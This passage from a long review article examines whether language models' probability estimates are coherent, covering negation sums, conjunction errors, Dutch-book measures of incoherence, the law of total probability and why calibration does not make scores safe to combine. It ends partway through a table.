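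Some labels already express a negation, so "the label is not contradiction" is a double negative, which a model might misread. Removing "contradiction" and "negative" from the comparison lowered Jev's error slightly, to 0.057, but raised Qwen's to 0.385, because Qwen handled the double negatives best. Its largest errors were on "entailment", where its first-token scores averaged 0.11 for the statement and 0.42 for the negation.

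The experiment did not control for paraphrase. Jev's scores for "not X" and "Y or Z" differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its error on negations, so part of that error may be general sensitivity to wording. Qwen was the only language model tested, and it ran with its reasoning mode off, so other models, or Qwen with reasoning, could do better.

### Why GPT-5 did so well on negations

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reports a far more favourable result for GPT-5. The study repeated an experiment in which Americans had estimated, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states. Each person answered 78 questions, including single results ("Biden wins Ohio") and combinations ("Biden wins Ohio and Missouri"). In November 2025, GPT-5 answered the same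 questions 553 times. Each prompt gave it the age, gender, education and home state of one participant and told it to answer as if the election result were unknown.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from 1, both candidates in one state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Mean distance from 1, all four outcomes in two states | 1.250 | 0.00108 |
| Conjunctions with a higher score than one of their parts | 58.5% | 18.8% |
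| Disjunctions with a lower score than one of their parts | 57.5% | 18.7% |

GPT-5 scored Trump 82 points above Biden in Missouri and Biden 39 points above Trump in Michigan, so its coherence did not come from giving every claim the same probability. In a smaller run about the 2028 election, with unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates, the negation scores were just as coherent and the conjunction errors fell to 12.9%, so knowledge of the real result doesn't explain the coherence either.

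A more likely explanation is that GPT-5 had access to its seven most recent questions and answers. The six questions about single results came first, so whenever it estimated Trump's chance in Ohio after Biden's, its answer for Biden was still available and it could subtract that answer from 100. Imannezhad and colleagues doubt that memory had much influence, but they did not vary the number of visible answers. The questions also contained no grammatical negations. "Not A" meant that the other candidate wins, so the experiment avoided the kind of statement that Qwen's first-token readout scored too low.

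The results for combinations fit this explanation. After the first seven questions about combinations, none of the answers about single results remained in view, and GPT-5 gave a conjunction a higher score than one of its parts in almost a fifth of cases. Some of these errors may be small. GPT-5's average scores imply that Trump had about a 91% chance in Missouri and a 30% chance in Michigan. If he won Michigan he would almost certainly win Missouri too, so the probability of winning both is close to 30%, and a score for both just one point above the Michigan score would count as an error.

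GPT-5's errors on conjunctions and disjunctions had a correlation of 0.97 across the 553 runs, compared with 0.03 across people. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest a common mechanism and point to a model of judgment based on quantum probability. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-5 works out "A or B" by the addition rule. If it gives 0.30 to A, 0.80 to B and, wrongly, 0.35 to "A and B", the rule gives 0.30 + 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.75 for "A or B", which is below the 0.80 for B. Each conjunction error would then produce a disjunction error of the same size, here 0.05.

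The same example shows how a set of scores can pass both kinds of sum test and still be incoherent. Suppose the four combinations of A and B have scores of 0.35 (both), 0.05 (only A), 0.45 (only B) and 0.15 (neither), while A scores 0.30 and its negation 0.70. Each set sums to 1, but the combinations imply a probability of 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40 for A, not 0.30.

Later models did worse on negations when they answered each question separately. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models 60 short scenarios and asked in separate prompts for the probability of success and of failure, such as passing an exam and not passing it. The two scores summed to 110% on average for GPT-5.4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fourteen models had averages above 100%, and the highest was 117%. When the scenario stated the relevant rate (for example, that 25% of applicants get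 in), every model repeated it and the average error was zero.

Cho and Koshiyama interpret sums above 100% as optimism. But their measure adds the scores for success and failure and subtracts 100, so it would be just as high for a model that overestimated failure. GPT-5.4-mini gave both success and failure average scores above 50%, which looks more like a tendency to agree with whichever outcome it is asked about. Jev's high scores for single labels could have the same cause.

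Training after the initial text prediction phase appears to affect these sums. Cho and Koshiyama compared base models with their chat versions and found that the average sum fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 percentage points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. Llama 3.2 1B went from 66% to 107%. A correction for one model's sums could therefore make another's worse.

### Conjunctions in separate prompts

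*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested conjunctions on newer models with 20 new character sketches in the style of the Linda problem. One sketch describes Tomasz, who hikes with a camera and keeps a list of every bird species he has seen. The conjunction combines an unlikely claim, that he drives a long-haul truck for a living, with a likely one, that he belongs to a birdwatching club. Each model scored both claims, their conjunction and their disjunction, either in four separate prompts or together in one.

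The table shows the conjunction's score minus the score of its unlikely part, in percentage points. If a model is coherent, this value is never positive. The figures for one prompt come from subtracting the reported difference between the two formats.

| Model | Separate prompts | One prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.0 | −2.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +9.6 | −7.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | +0.1 | −3.3 |
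| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | −1.1 | −4.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 | −3.8 |

The two open models made a large systematic error with separate prompts, but their average error disappeared when the prompt showed all four statements together. The other models' average errors were below zero in both formats, except for Gemini 3.8 Flash with low reasoning, which averaged 0.1 points above zero with separate prompts. Averages can hide individual violations, especially when they are this close to zero, but the results agree with those of Cho and Koshiyama, who found conjunction errors in at most 10% of cases for five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large.

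Jhang tested whether having a model write five estimates with weights, then taking their weighted mean, would reduce conjunction errors. It did not do so reliably in either format. The five estimates come from one reply, so they are not independent and their errors may not cancel.

Jhang also gave four models, including Qwen3-8B, problems with three exclusive and exhaustive options. When the models scored each option in a separate prompt, the average sum was 100.3%, much closer to 100% than Jev's or Qwen's sums. However, rescaling each set of scores to sum to 100% reduced the average error from 8.4 to 7.0 points. Rescaling changes nothing when a set already sums to 100%, so some sums must have been too high and others too low, cancelling out in the average. The average sum was furthest from 100%, at 102.6%, when Jhang told the models to make the scores add up.

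### Whether incoherent scores imply incoherent beliefs

None of these tests measures belief directly. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence they observed in Qwen3.8-27B comes partly from the readout. The model's first-token scores for a claim and its negation summed to 0.74 on average, and its verbalized scores to 1.05. If the model had one coherent credence about each item, at least one readout did not match it. The Bayesian Sampler gives a more detailed account of how this could happen, since its hidden probabilities are coherent and only the reported ones violate the axioms.

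Coherent scores are equally poor evidence of coherent beliefs. As Li and colleagues point out, a program that gave 1/3 to every single-label statement and 2/3 to every statement ruling a label out would pass all their tests without reading the text. They checked that the models were not doing this, and found that the label with the highest yes/no score was correct for 64% of items with Jev and 56% with Qwen's first-token readout, compared with 33% for guessing. GPT-5's near-perfect sums could equally come from settled beliefs about each state or from calculating a score by subtraction, using an earlier answer.

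An aggregation rule uses the scores it receives. Bayesian updating, for example, will use a score of 0.14 or 0.86 even if the hidden probability behind that score is more extreme.

### When the decision depends on the phrasing

Suppose a publisher uses a language model to check each sentence of an article against a source document, and keeps only the sentences that the source entails. One developer has the model score the statement "the label is entailment" and keeps a sentence if the score is at least 0.5. Another has the model score "the label is not entailment" and deletes a sentence if the score is above 0.5. If the two scores sum to 1, as the probability axioms require, the two systems always make the same decision.

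Qwen's average first-token scores for these statements, 0.11 and 0.42, lead the two systems to opposite decisions. The first system deletes the sentence because 0.11 is too low to keep it, while the second keeps it because 0.42 is too low to delete it. Scores that sum to more than 1 can reverse these decisions. If a model gives 0.62 to the statement and 0.51 to its negation, the first system keeps the sentence and the second deletes it.

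In the data of Li and colleagues, a threshold of 0.5 would produce such a conflict in 32 of the 480 pairs for Jev, 57 for Qwen's verbalized scores and 200 for its first-token scores. These counts apply only to that threshold. If the publisher wants to be 90% sure, the first system keeps a sentence that scores 0.9 or above, and the second deletes it if its negation scores above 0.1. If the sentence scores 0.93 and its negation 0.12, the first system keeps the sentence and the second deletes it, even though the scores add up to 1.05, which is close to 1.

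The developers could instead ask which of the three labels applies and use the probability of each option. Those probabilities sum to 1 automatically, but this does not show which phrasing gives the right probabilities. Jev's multiple-choice and yes/no scores for the same label differed by 0.091 on average, and by 0.096 after the yes/no scores were rescaled to sum to 1. Developers therefore need to retest a threshold that works for one form of question before using it with another.

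## Whether larger sets of linked scores fit one probability distribution

Scores can pass every simple sum test and still be incoherent. In the previous section's last example, the scores for A and its negation summed to 1, and so did the scores for the four combinations of A and B, but the combinations implied a probability of 0.40 for A, whose own score was 0.30. Testing more rules one at a time would catch this error but might miss others, because the number of relations between claims grows quickly with the number of claims. A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti makes it possible to test all these relations at once.

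### The largest guaranteed profit

A model's scores can be treated as a bookmaker's prices for tickets that each pay $1 if a certain event happens. A trader can buy or sell any number of tickets, including fractions of one. By de Finetti's 1937 theorem, the scores for a finite set of events fit some probability distribution if and only if the trader has no Dutch book, which is a combination of bets that makes a profit whatever happens.

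Half of the theorem is easy to prove. If the scores fit a distribution, each ticket's price equals its average payout under that distribution. Every combination of bets then has an average profit of zero, so none can make money in every outcome. The other half, that every incoherent set of scores allows a Dutch book, is harder to prove.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure how incoherent a set of scores is. They calculate the largest profit the trader can guarantee when the tickets bought and sold add up to at most one:

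max over b of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the score for event i, and bᵢ is the number of tickets the trader buys (negative if the trader sells). Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. This is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that software can solve exactly even for many events.

In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two events that could not both happen, and 0.8167 to the event that one or the other would happen. The first two scores sum to 0.7833, but in a single probability distribution they would sum to the third score. A trader can profit from this gap if a ticket on each event pays $1 when the event happens and is priced at the model's score. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each of the two events for $0.2611 in total and sells a third of a ticket on their union for $0.2722. If either event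 happens, the trader collects a third of a dollar on one ticket and pays out the same amount on the union ticket. If neither happens, no ticket pays. In both cases, the trader keeps the $0.0111 difference.

The number also has a meaning that does not involve betting. Andrews and Sarkar show that the scores can be made coherent without changing any of them by more than this number, and that no smaller limit would be enough. In the example, raising the first two scores by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, and the first two now add up to the third, apart from rounding. Since the correct probabilities are coherent, we know before the outcome that at least one score is wrong by 0.0111 or more.

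If the scores for a claim and its negation sum to 1.10, a bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.05. The six scores for A, its negation and the four combinations pass both sum tests but still allow a guaranteed profit of 0.033. The guaranteed profit depends on which events the tester includes, and adding events never lowers it.

### Fourteen questions about the next day's return

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on stock returns, for which the logical relations between events are known exactly. They chose two stocks for each of 50 trading dates between August 15 and December 23, 2025, which gave 100 "stock-days". The prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. The returns were in units of their own standard deviation, so −1 meant a fall of one standard deviation.

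The next day's return could fall in one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or 1 and above. The models estimated the probability of each range, each pair of ranges and each group of three, 14 events in all. Each question went to a separate session with no access to the other answers, and the prompt asked for four decimal places.

The most coherent model was the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021. The profit reached 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days. These errors are small, but far larger than the 0.00005 that rounding could cause. The least coherent model was Mistral Small 3.2, with an average of 0.199, roughly 100 times as much. A program that answered 0.5 to all 14 questions would score 0.25. The other 13 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell between gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 3.2.

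The models varied much less in accuracy than in coherence. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. The models' scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy.

This contrast is partly arithmetic, because missing the correct probability by 0.10 adds only the square of that error, 0.01, to the expected Brier score. The next day's return is also very hard to predict, which left little room for a good forecaster to stand out. If returns followed a normal curve, someone who ignored the price history and always gave the curve's probabilities would have a Brier score of about 0.205, in the middle of the models' range.

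Even so, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Several models may have been trained on data covering the test dates, which could improve both coherence and accuracy, because a model that had memorized the outcomes would answer only 0 or 1. Brier scores close to 0.2 suggest that the models had memorized little. The correlation describes these 15 models and need not hold for others, since a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still inaccurate, for example by being certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

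### What made the same model more or less coherent

The remaining experiments used only gpt-oss-120b. Its scores were less coherent when the questions had more logical connections. Adding joint events, such as two stocks both falling by more than one standard deviation, raised the guaranteed profit by an average of 0.0024. Adding events can never lower the guaranteed profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight events each. Some sets contained every part of an event, so the parts' probabilities had to add up to the probability of the whole. Other sets spread out the joint events so that fewer such sums applied. The guaranteed profit was higher for the first kind of set, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

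Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The experimenters added one of seven notes from the person requesting the forecast, and most of the notes made the scores significantly less coherent, by as much as a factor of ten. Coherence fell most when the person expressed optimism, or said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. It also fell when the person mentioned that a phone battery was at 70% or that they had drunk coffee that morning.

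A number in the prompt can make scores incoherent by pulling them all in the same direction. Suppose the gut feeling moves every score a tenth of the way towards 0.70. The scores for the four ranges, which should sum to 1, then sum to 0.9 + 4 × 0.07 = 1.18. A trader who sells a quarter of a ticket on each range at these prices makes a sure profit of 0.045. A person's hunch might be weak evidence about one event, but it cannot raise the probability of all four.

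Relevant information did not always improve coherence. A summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range did, but instructions to count those returns and then apply judgment made coherence much worse, as did a news headline about the company. The headline could still have made the forecasts more accurate, but it was one more thing the model could interpret differently from one question to the next.

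Averaging up to five answers to each question helped only slightly, because in 95% of cases the answer was the same all five times. But asking all 14 questions in one prompt reduced the guaranteed profit almost to the level of rounding error. This agrees with Jhang's finding that two open models stopped making conjunction errors on average once they saw all the statements together. Asking the questions together is of limited use to a system that collects scores from separate sessions, from different models or at different times.

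### Ten checks from 2024

Andrews and Sarkar built on *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), which also used guaranteed profits but tested one small group of linked questions at a time. That paper defined ten checks, including negation, paraphrase, conjunction and conditional probability, and applied them to questions about real events. The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini.

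Their trader bets against a market maker whose prices follow a logarithmic rule, so errors near 0 and 1 cost more. For a claim with score p and a negation with score q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

The logarithmic measure is 0.010 for scores of 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.057 for scores of 0.89 and 0.01. Both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.10, and Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 0.05 for both. Their measure better indicates how much incoherence harms an average, while the logarithmic measure is closer to what matters when a system multiplies odds.

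Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the violation was at least as bad as giving a claim a score of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks and 41% of the conditional checks, which require P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B).

Coherence also correlated with accuracy in this study, but the correlation varied by check. Across forecasters, violations of the conditional rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on the forecasting sites' questions and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. One reason may be that some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who always says 0.5 passes the negation check but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. In a related experiment, adjusting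 GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy one check did not reliably improve its accuracy or its results on the other checks.

### The law of total probability

One of the ten checks was the law of total probability, which connects a direct estimate with an estimate built up from cases. If exactly one of the cases z₁, z₂, … holds, then

P(X) = P(z₁) × P(X given z₁) + P(z₂) × P(X given z₂) + …

*Latent Coherence* (Potash 2026) gives the example of a textile plant that may close. Three sources have reported on the possible closure, and each is either careful or careless. Given their track records and reports, one of them, the *Vigoum Gazette*, has a 0.258 probability of being careful. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the *Gazette* is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The probability of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, and a direct estimate should give the same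 number.

Scientist AI, a design from the research organization LawZero, depends on this agreement. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that estimates the probabilities of statements and has no goals of its own. Its central part, the Predictor, can answer a question directly, in a single pass through the network, or indirectly. For an indirect answer, another component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for the evidence. The Predictor then estimates how probable each statement is and what would follow from it, and the system averages the results. Bengio and colleagues expect the direct answers to be fast but "potentially incoherent", and plan to train the Predictor by removing inconsistencies.

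Scientist AI is supposed to withhold an output when the predicted log-odds of harm from giving it exceed those from giving no answer by more than a set amount. If a direct estimate falls below that limit but an estimate built up from cases lies above it, whether the system withholds the output depends on which estimate it uses.

The safety argument also relies partly on coherence. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in many related answers at once, and Bengio and colleagues argue that training for consistency penalizes such coordinated errors. A consistent Predictor could still be wrong because of poor data or a poor starting assumption.

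### Direct answers and answers built from cases

In October 2026 Potash tested whether seven models satisfied the law without special training. The items resembled the textile plant example. Some concerned the reliability of sources, others a machine fault with three possible causes, and others a claim made up of several linked sub-claims with invented names. About a third of the items stated all the relevant probabilities or rates, and the rest used words such as "usually". The models had to infer the hidden case from records in the prompt. In separate calls, each model estimated the probability of X directly, the probability of each case, and the probability of X in each case.

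Potash measured the gap in log-odds between the direct answer and the model's own decomposition. Near a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

A gap can arise because the model's answers change with the wording of the questions. If three wordings of the same questions give gaps of +0.3, 0 and −0.3, the answers vary but the gaps average to zero. If all three give +0.3, the judgments conflict regardless of wording. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, measured how much the gaps varied between them, and subtracted the share of this variation that remains in an average of three. The remainder is the part of the gap that persists across wordings.

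| Model | Average gap | Persistent part | Wording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The persistent part can exceed the average gap because the average covers 90 items, while the last two columns use a subset of them and give extra weight to large gaps. The subset is small and the estimates are rough. For Claude Opus 5.5, the persistent part could be as high as 0.14. The persistent part was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5.

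GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own decompositions by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average, which is good enough for many purposes. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equal average gaps, but the gaps followed different patterns. GLM's mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging over wordings should remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's varied about as much with the wording, but around values other than zero, so averaging would remove the variation but leave a persistent gap. A fixed correction would not help much either, because the persistent gaps were positive for some items and negative for others.

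The models did well when the questions about sources and machines gave all the numbers and so amounted to a calculation, with no model's average gap exceeding 0.055. The gaps were largest when the claim had several linked parts and the prompt described the evidence only in words, reaching 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Vague wording alone doesn't explain this, since the same two models had gaps of only 0.08 and 0.11 on machine faults described in words.

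A model could estimate every component probability correctly and still give a poor direct answer. One item gave data on 300 batteries and asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if a technician charged it with the slow protocol, whichever production line it came from. DeepSeek V4-Pro gave the right share of batteries from each line and the right success rate for each, which together imply 0.605. Its direct answer was 0.6735, the success rate among the batteries that had been charged slowly. That figure is too high because technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from the more reliable line.

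Longer reasoning did not make models more coherent. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared wordings of the same question within each model. The wordings that produced more reasoning had neither larger nor smaller gaps.

### What a large gap reveals about the answer

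Potash knew the correct probability for every item and so could compare the gaps with actual errors. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was two to five times as large for gaps above 0.5 as for gaps of at most 0.1. This comparison rests on only two gaps above 0.5 for GPT-6.1 Sol and four for Claude Opus 5.5.

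The gap between two estimates of the same quantity must be somewhat connected to their error, because if they are far apart, at least one of them is far from the truth. The gap is still useful, because a system can calculate it without knowing the answer and send cases with large gaps to a person. But a small gap doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate, since both can be wrong by the same amount.

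The gap also does not show which estimate is more accurate. When the gap was above 0.5, the decomposition was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. Over all items, the decomposition beat the direct answer less than half the time for every model. A developer who always broke questions into cases would therefore improve some models' answers and make others' worse.

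*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues, July 2026) reports a more favourable result for decomposition on a different kind of question. Models estimated figures for a whole population and for smaller and smaller groups within it, formed by splitting the population in two, splitting each half again, and so on. The researchers then combined the group estimates in proportion to the groups' weights. By the law of total probability, every level of splitting should give the same total, but current frontier models widely violated this. When the models answered as members of particular groups, totals built from the finer groups were often closer to real human data than direct estimates for the whole population.

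Wolf and colleagues call this pattern the "macro fallacy". Suppose a population is half urban and half rural, and a model estimates support for a policy at 60% in urban areas and 30% in rural areas. Its estimate of overall support should then be 45%. If its overall estimate is instead 55% and the true figure is 44%, the group estimates contained useful information that the overall estimate did not reflect. These results may differ from Potash's because Potash's models had to infer the probability of each hidden case from indirect evidence. When DeepSeek V4-Pro had a large gap, these probabilities were its weakest component. The relative sizes of groups in a population are often easier to find out.

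### Changes in probability after new evidence

Bayesian updating needs scores that change by the right amount when evidence arrives. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this with token probabilities. In one of their examples, a text continues with "My favourite author is" followed by either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the statement "I prefer reading social observers." For two alternatives c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' theorem requires

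log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)].

The left side is the observed change in log-odds after the model reads the evidence. The right side is the expected change, which the experimenters calculated from the probability of the evidence after each author's name.

They calculated the correlation between the two sides over 6,460 cases in ten categories. The models came from five families, had at most about 15 billion parameters and had been trained only to predict text. All the correlations were positive. Qwen2.5 with 14.8 billion parameters reached 0.74, compared with 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2. Across models, the correlation rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters (r = 0.906).

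Observed changes can correlate highly with expected changes and still be the wrong size. For a perfect Bayesian, each unit of expected change would produce one unit of observed change. The ratio was below 1 for every model, and about 0.3 to 0.48 for the models that Imran and colleagues list in detail. At 0.48, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 would multiply the odds by only about 2.9. Noise in the expected changes may explain some of this shortfall, because it lowers the slope of a fitted line. Imran and colleagues also suspect that the shortfall is related to the evidence sentences being much less probable than the names.

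This matters to a system that has to derive likelihood ratios. It could compare the model's odds before and after the evidence, or the probabilities the model gives the evidence under each alternative. The two methods agree for a coherent source, but for these models the first would usually make the evidence look weaker than the second would.

This may not be incoherence. The same two sentences in a different order are a different text, and probability theory does not require a text predictor to treat the two orders alike. The equation applies only if the token probabilities are meant to be probabilities of the claims. Imran and colleagues leave open whether they are, and whether the results extend to larger models or models with further training.

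### Whether next-word predictors must be open to a Dutch book

The incoherence described so far is an empirical finding, and better training might remove it. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that it cannot, because the incoherence comes from how language models produce text. Suppose two events, A and B, cannot both happen, and a model divides its probability among three accounts of how likely each one is.

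| Account | Model's probability for the account | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each account is coherent. But if the software always picks the most probable answer, the model gives 30% for A and 40% for B, as in account 1. It gives 30% for "A or B", because accounts 2 and 3 both give that number and have a combined probability of 0.6. Someone betting at these prices could buy a $100 ticket on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sell one on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so the bettor loses $40 whatever happens. On Andrews and Sarkar's measure, the trader on the other side has a guaranteed profit of 0.133.

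The error arises because the most probable values of several quantities may not add up, but their averages do. A person with the same doubts would weight each account by its probability and give 21%, 25% and 46%.

Goldstein's argument assumes that the software picks the most probable answer or draws one at random. Models write text this way, but a system does not have to use a single written number. In the example, the averages of many random draws would approach 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent. A program with access to token probabilities can calculate such averages directly, much as Merdjanovska and colleagues did with the probabilities of digits. In reply to a similar proposal, Goldstein argues that probabilities inside a model do not guide its actions as beliefs do. That may be right, but an aggregation rule can use the numbers even if they are not beliefs.

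The argument also assumes that the token probabilities are "semantically coherent", meaning that they all follow from one set of probabilities for the claims. Goldstein requires this of an ideally rational model but does not present it as a description of existing models. In September 2026, Qwen3.8-27B's first-token scores for a claim and its negation summed to 0.74 on average instead of 1, so it did not meet the requirement. A model with such scores is open to a Dutch book because they do not sum to 1, which is a simpler reason than the one Goldstein gives.

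Goldstein's mechanism also requires the model's probability to be spread over different answers. In the general version of the argument, the leading account has a probability below 0.5. Andrews and Sarkar's repeated questions test this. If no answer has a probability above 0.5, five independent draws will all match at most about 6% of the time. With gpt-oss-120b, they matched 95% of the time. The model put nearly all its probability on one number for most questions, and its numbers were still incoherent. Goldstein's mechanism can therefore explain little of the incoherence in that experiment, though it may explain more in models whose answers vary, such as GLM 5.3.

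Goldstein doubts that models could be so certain of their answers, because training to predict varied human text penalizes extreme probabilities. But many current models reason before they answer, and once a model has worked out a weighted average in its reasoning, only one number is a sensible continuation. On Potash's fully specified questions about sources and machine faults, the gaps for GPT-6.1 Sol rounded to zero at three decimal places, although each answer came from a separate call. Separate answers from a next-word predictor can evidently agree when the problem has a definite solution that the model can calculate.

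Goldstein accepts that the argument does not apply when the model has its earlier answers in context, since a model that has assigned 30% to A and 40% to B can then assign 70% to "A or B". Incoherence nearly disappeared when gpt-oss-120b answered all 14 questions together, which supports this exception.

Goldstein's conclusion holds up well as a prediction about current models, since all 15 models in Andrews and Sarkar's main test allowed some guaranteed profit on average. The claim that the architecture makes this inevitable is much less well supported. All 15 models generate text by predicting tokens, but their incoherence differed by a factor of about 100. Most of that difference must therefore come from training, size or the use of reasoning.

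## Why calibration does not make scores safe to combine

A developer might accept that a model's scores are incoherent but argue that this does not matter if they are calibrated. When scores are calibrated, about 80% of the claims scored at 0.8 are true, whatever scores the model would have given to their negations.

Suppose a calibrated weather forecast gives a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and 80% on the other half. Someone who carries an umbrella only on the 80% days makes the right choice 80% of the time, and no other response to the forecasts would do better. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain a general theorem. Scores are calibrated if and only if nobody who takes them at face value, and has no other information, could gain by systematically replacing one action with another.

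Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* proves that a coherent forecaster must expect to be calibrated, but calibrated scores need not be coherent. The theorem also covers a person with a single score for each case, whereas an aggregation rule has several.

### Two calibrated answers that contradict each other

Suppose a claim X has a true probability of 0.9 in half of all cases and 0.5 in the other half. A model scores X correctly in both halves, but its score for "X is false" is always 0.3.

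| Cases | True probability of X | Score for X | Score for "not X" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Second half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The scores for X are calibrated, and so are the scores for "not X", which is true in 10% of the first half and 50% of the second, or 30% overall. Yet the two scores never sum to 1. If they were used as prices for tickets that pay $1 when the answer is true, a trader could make a guaranteed 20 cents on every case by selling both tickets when the prices sum to $1.20 and buying both when they sum to $0.80.

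The choice between asking about X and asking about "not X" also changes decisions. Suppose acting gains 1 point if X is true and loses 4 if it is false, so acting is worthwhile only when the probability of X is above 0.8. A system that uses the score for X acts in the first half of the cases and gains an average of 0.5 points each time. A system that uses the score for "not X" always infers a probability of 0.7 for X, so it never acts. Neither could do better with its own score alone, as the theorem requires. If a developer averages the score for X with 1 minus the score for "not X", the results are 0.8 in the first half of the cases and 0.6 in the second. The true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, so the average is miscalibrated even though both original scores are calibrated.

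The sums in the table average exactly 1, as they must when both forms of a question are calibrated on the same cases. A test that reported only the average sum would therefore miss the contradictions in individual pairs. But if the average isn't 1, at least one form must be miscalibrated, and we can tell this without knowing the right answers. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B's first-token scores were too low on average both for "the label is X" and for "the label is not X", so both forms were miscalibrated. Calibrating each form would correct these averages, but individual pairs could still sum to 1.2 or 0.8.

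Recalibration can even make scores less coherent. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search on questions released between May and July 2026. In one comparison, Platt scaling increased violations of the rule that the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes must sum to 1 by 28%, and made the Brier score 1.7% worse. Platt scaling is a standard correction that multiplies the log-odds of every score by one constant and adds another, both fitted to known outcomes. The added constant can cause such violations because it moves the scores of a claim and its negation in the same direction. For example, if it halves the odds of every score, 0.80 and 0.20 become 0.67 and 0.11, and their sum falls from 1 to 0.78.

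A tester could catch the contradiction in the table by looking at both scores together. Among cases where X has a score of 0.9, "not X" is true 10% of the time, not 30%. But this check needs known outcomes for every combination of scores, and five linked questions with ten possible scores each have 100,000 combinations.

### Calibrated scores with a miscalibrated average

The average of calibrated scores may not be calibrated, even when all the scores answer the same question. Suppose two independent sources are each right 80% of the time, and X is as likely to be true as false before either reports. Each source gives X a score of 0.8 if its evidence favours X and 0.2 if it does not, so both are calibrated. When both scores are 0.8, their average is also 0.8. But each score has a likelihood ratio of 4, so together they raise the odds of X from 1 to 16, a probability of about 0.94.

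| Scores | Share of cases | Average | How often X is true |
|---|---|---|---|
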